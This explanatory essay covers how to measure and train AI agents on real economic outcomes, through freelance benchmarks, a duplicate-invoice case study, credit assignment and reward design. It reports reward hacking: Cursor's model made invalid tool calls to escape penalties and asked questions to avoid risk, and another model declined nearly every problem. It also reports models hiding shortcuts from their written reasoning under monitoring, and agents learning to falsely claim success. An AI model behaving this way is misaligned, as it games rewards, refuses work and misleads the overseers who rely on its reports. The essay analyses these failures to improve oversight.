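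Andon Labs also runs real vending machines, and had installed seven in company offices by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines. The first phase of Project Vend, its collaboration with Anthropic, lost money because mistakes accumulated and customers exploited discounts. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports better results in the second phase, which introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once. Nobody can tell which of these changes helped. The owner of a real shop also can't rerun a good month to find out whether it was luck.

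### Payment for freelance work

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, published in February 2025, uses 1,488 software tasks for which a company had paid freelancers a total of $1 million. In about half of them, the agent writes code and succeeds if the code passes tests that operate the finished application. In the rest, the agent chooses among freelancers' proposals and succeeds if it picks the same one as the company's manager. The best model at first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed tasks worth about $400,000. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 81.4% of the coding tasks in the public part of the benchmark. That figure is a share of tasks, so it can't be converted into dollars.

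Scoring by price gives more weight to the work that clients valued most. A $32,000 feature counts as much as 640 bug fixes at $50 each, so one lucky success can shift the total. An agent can also earn money on the proposal tasks by guessing. If each task offered four proposals, choosing at random would earn about a quarter of the money. The original fixes are public, so they may be in a model's training data.

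The agent is credited with the price when its code passes the tests, but no client pays it. Maintainers often reject code that passes tests. The price also stays the same if the code causes a failure a month later.

### Acceptance by a client

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) comes closer to measuring a client's decision. It covers 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including floor plans, animations, audio work and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the same brief and files. Three reviewers compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as at least equally good. The reviewers agree with each other about 94% of the time.

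| Agent | Results published | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | Late 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | about 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) quotes the November scores from a comparison by Anthropic. Fable 5.2's score corresponds to 99 of 240 projects, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 48%.

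Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limit was $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. Agents also had up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Fable 5.2 scores nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the RLI. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Opus 5.5 still leads on two benchmarks where a judge assesses the finished work. Those benchmarks use different tasks from the RLI, so the use of a judge may not explain Opus 5.5's lead.

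The RLI leaves out work that involves talking to the client and work that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. It therefore excludes many tasks with late outcomes. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the RLI's tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could replace a whole profession.

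The research organisation Epoch AI has tried a stricter test on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent can earn most of the points for a task and still hand in work that its employer would send back.

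The finance manager's acceptance would not have exposed the second chair payment, because the manager would accept "paid" as readily the second time as the first. The mistake left the company's bank balance $4,800 too low, but that balance also reflects thousands of other transactions, so someone has to trace the loss back to the run that caused it.

### Matching a late outcome to a run

Suppose the company counts its furniture in December and finds 40 fewer chairs than its asset register lists. The delivery record rules out theft. A clerk then finds that the register's entries are based on two invoices, INV-2207 from March and INV2207 from April.

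Only the April run made a mistake. If a program attached the bad outcome to every run that mentioned the chairs, it would also penalise the March run, which paid a genuine invoice. The company can tell the two runs apart eight months later only if it kept the right information.

| What to keep in April | How it helps in December |
|---|---|
| The run's identifier on every ledger entry | It leads from the asset register to the run |
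| The full log, with the results of each search | It shows whether the agent saw the March invoice |
| The versions of the model, instructions and tools | The company can run the same agent again |
| A copy of the records the agent could read | The live ledger has changed since April |

The log shows that the agent searched for INV2207 and found nothing. It never saw the March invoice, so this was an error and not a concealed failure.

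### Assigning responsibility

The agent's search, the supplier's billing software, the missing purchase order and the accounting software's treatment of hyphens all contributed. If the company blames only the agent, it may retrain the agent and leave the other causes in place.

One way to assign responsibility is to replay the April run in a test copy of the ledger and change one thing at a time. An agent may act differently on each attempt, so each version needs several replays. The effect of a change is

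effect = share of original replays that pay twice − share of changed replays that pay twice

Suppose 20 replays of each version give these results.

| Change | Replays that pay twice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | |
| Tell the agent to look out for duplicates | 12 of 20 | 40 points |
| Show the agent the supplier's other invoices for the same amount | 1 of 20 | 95 points |
| Make the software ignore punctuation in invoice numbers | 0 of 20 | 100 points |
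| Require a purchase order and a matching delivery | 0 of 20 | 100 points |

The effects add up to 335 points, so they aren't shares of blame. Several changes would each have prevented the payment on their own. The overseer can choose among them by how much effort they take and what else they would catch. Ignoring punctuation takes little effort but wouldn't stop an invoice entered under a second supplier name, which the delivery match would.

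In this run, the agent read the invoice correctly, entered the right amount and used the right bank account. Its one weak step was the search. In machine learning, *credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps deserve the reward or the blame. A training method that gives the whole run one low score also discourages the correct steps. Over thousands of runs the effect largely averages out, because the correct steps also appear in successful runs, but it doesn't with a single rare failure.

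It also matters whether anyone had told the agent what to do. Besides their test based on user complaints, Sun and colleagues built separate tests for two kinds of problem in code. In one, they deleted requirements from the task description, so a monitor had to notice choices that the description no longer covered. In the other, they left the description complete but altered the code to contradict it in ways that the existing tests didn't detect. If the company's instructions never mentioned duplicates, the instructions need fixing first, but if they told the agent to compare amounts and it didn't, the agent needs attention.

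### Notes, tools or training

The overseer can return the lesson to the agent in three ways.

| Method | For the duplicate invoice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Save a note that the agent reads before later tasks | "Before paying, look for earlier invoices from this supplier for the same amount" | The note is too narrow, too broad or wrong |
| Change the instructions or tools | The software ignores punctuation and checks deliveries | The rule blocks legitimate payments |
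| Train the model | Reward it in simulated ledgers when each supplier is paid once | The model learns a shortcut that works only in the simulation |

A note that mentions only INV-2207 won't help the agent catch a duplicate payment to the next supplier, and a note that forbids two equal payments would stop the monthly rent. The overseer should therefore test each note on old duplicates and on legitimate repeat payments before the agent uses it.

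Notes can help on new tasks if the feedback behind them is reliable. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Zhang and colleagues had an agent attempt tasks in AppWorld while other models turned its experience into a growing list of lessons. On separate test tasks, the agent's average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4%. It still reached 57.2% when the lessons came only from what happened as the code ran, without the right answers. But when the task was labelling figures in company filings, learning without the right answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. A wrong label usually doesn't produce an error message, as faulty code often does, so the agent could save a bad lesson as a good one.

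When a clear rule can prevent a fault, changing the tool is usually the safest fix. The change applies to every agent that uses the software, and the company can reverse it. Training makes more sense when no simple rule covers the decision, such as whether two differently worded invoices are for the same legal work.

The company behind the code editor Cursor has trained models on feedback from real users. In September 2025, it described a model that suggests edits as a programmer types. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is

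0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These were new suggestions in live use, although a programmer can accept code that later turns out to be wrong.

In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for an agent that carries out whole tasks. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also found ways around the reward. Cursor at first discarded runs with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

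Agarwal and colleagues saw a related failure in their experiments with audits. When they trained the code-writing model without an auditor that learned alongside it, the model ended up declining almost every problem.

None of these experiments waited months for an outcome. Cursor's feedback arrived while people were using the product, and the other experiments could run the code immediately. For duplicate invoices, the shortage of examples is as serious as the delay. If one payment in 1,000 is a duplicate and the company discovers a tenth of them, it finds only one duplicate per 10,000 payments.

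The company could build simulated cases from that one. It might train the agent on ledgers where invoice numbers lose a hyphen or gain a space, then test it on ledgers with changed capitalization, a second name for the same supplier, and genuine repeat orders. If the agent improves only on hyphens and spaces, it has not learned to avoid duplicate payments in general.

### Rewarding the report instead of the result

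A company that wants faster feedback may reward whatever an LLM judge approves. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks and the judge accepts 95% of its successes. The judge also accepts 90% of the failures that the agent reports as "paid", but only 10% of those the agent reports as "could not complete".

| Agent's behaviour | Calculation | Share of tasks rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its failures honestly | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% | 78% |
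| Halves its failures and reports the rest honestly | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% | 86.5% |
| Fails as often but always writes "paid" | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% | 94% |

The agent gains about twice as much reward by changing its wording as by halving its failures, so training on this reward will tend to produce false claims of success.

Judges that inspect the work can have the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety's judge for the RLI opens the files in the applications a client would use. The researchers set its threshold so that its acceptance rate on earlier models matched the human rate, then applied it to newer models.

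| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. A company that trained agents on the judge's verdicts would mostly reward unacceptable work. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it remains useful for comparing them.

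Such a judge can miss a poor 3D model when the picture looks good. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A reviewer has to open the 3D model to notice this, which takes software skills that judges often lack.

Penalising an agent for admitting something can be worse than rewarding it for what it claims. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement,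 even though the model had partly learned to leave them out.

OpenAI had reported a similar result from a deliberate experiment in March 2025. When it penalised a model for writing about cheating on coding tasks, the model kept cheating but wrote about it less. The same could happen with invoices. If an agent loses reward whenever it writes "I did not check the delivery record", it can avoid the loss by checking the record or by leaving out the sentence, and leaving it out takes less work.

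The reward should therefore depend on what happened, and an agent that honestly reports a failure should score higher than one that hides it. In an example, Agarwal and colleagues assign a value of 1 to a correct answer, 0.1 to declining, and −1 to a wrong answer that nobody catches. If an agent is right with probability p and nobody checks, its expected value from answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which exceeds the 0.1 for declining only when p is above 55%. If the reward were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing would always be at least as good as declining.

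### Which outcomes to train on

The main argument for training on outcomes is that every other signal depends on somebody's guess about what matters. The second chair payment passed the checks the company had thought of, so an agent trained on those checks has no reason to look at deliveries. An agent trained on whether suppliers received the right money could learn to look at deliveries, even if nobody had written a rule about them.

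However, companies hear about a biased sample of outcomes. Suppose 90% of underpaid suppliers complain, but only 5% of overpaid ones do. If the agent loses one point for each reported mistake, it loses an average of 0.9 points per underpayment and 0.05 per overpayment. Training will therefore teach it to pay too much when it is unsure of the amount. Vending-Bench has a similar gap, because a broken promise lowers the score only if it reduces the final balance.

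Random audits answer much of this objection, because they find overpayments as readily as underpayments. Strict limits on the agent's actions can cover harms that the score leaves out, such as lying to a supplier. The overseer should also check that the agent can't affect which of its runs count, something Cursor's model did with its broken tool calls.

It can also make sense to keep some outcome measures out of training. If a company trains its agent to reduce complaints and they fall from 2% of payments to 0.5%, the agent may be making fewer mistakes, or only fewer that people complain about. The second explanation is more likely if random audits not used in training still find errors in 3% of payments, as they did before. If the company had also trained the agent on the audits, it would have no independent way to tell.

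Scale Labs keeps 230 of the RLI's 240 projects private so that models can't train on them. This prevents memorisation, but an agent trained to please similar reviewers on other projects could still learn to make its work look better than it is. To detect that, the overseer needs a different measure, such as whether a builder could use the agent's floor plan.

The best objection to holding outcomes back from training is that the agent can't learn from them. If the overseer trains the agent on 200 of 300 audits, only 100 remain for measurement. If all 100 find correct payments, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, compared with 1% if all 300 had been held back and found correct payments. It would also be hard to justify leaving a known fault in place to preserve a measurement when the fault is sending money to the wrong people.

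When a held-out audit uncovers a duplicate payment, the company can recover the money and correct the software at once. It then draws a new random sample to measure the repaired system. The original audit can be added to the training data afterwards, as long as the overseer stops counting it as independent evidence.

Outcome measures can also become biased without any training, if a company uses them to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose it tries ten versions, all with a true error rate of 5%, and audits 200 payments made by each. By chance alone, the best version will show an error rate of about 2.6% on average. If the company picks that version and reports its score, it will understate the error rate, because it used the same audits to choose the version. Auditing a fresh sample of that version's payments would give an estimate of around 5%.
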